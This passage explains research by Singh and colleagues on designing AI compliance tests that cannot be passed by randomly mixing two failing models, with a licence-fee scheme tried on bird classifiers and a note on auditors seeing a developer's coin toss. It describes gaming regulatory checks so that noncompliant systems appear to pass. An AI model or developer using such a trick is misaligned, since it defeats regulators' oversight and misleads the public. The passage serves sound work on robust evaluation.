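Singh and colleagues show that the regulator can avoid this problem only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. (Technically, the set of failing results must also include its boundary.) A requirement on the average score meets this condition. If the required average were above 80 percent, A, B and any mixture of them would all fail, because a mixture's average can't exceed the better model's. Requirements on the worst-scoring group usually don't meet the condition, and neither do checklists that require a pass in several subjects.

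A regulator that wants to keep the two-subject rule could also fail every possible mixture of failing systems. In the example, a system would then need an average above 85 percent, so an honest developer whose model blocks 80 percent in both subjects would fail. The alternative is to require a weighted average that gives more weight to the subject that matters most. Honest developers would then pass, but a strong score in one subject could make up for a weak one in the other.

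When a requirement does meet the condition, the regulator can charge developers a fee to enter the market and issue licences whose value depends on test results. Compliant developers then expect to earn back more than the fee, while noncompliant developers stay out because they expect to lose money. Singh and colleagues tried this with two models that identify birds in photographs. One relied too much on the background, such as water behind a waterbird, and the other had been trained to avoid this. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, the licence for the model trained to avoid the problem reached the maximum, while the other model's licence was never worth enough to cover the fee.

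The proof assumes that developers know how good their models are and won't enter a market where they expect to lose money. It also assumes that the regulator can't see inside the system. An auditor with records of which model answered each request could see Tarn's coin toss and could require A and B to pass separately.
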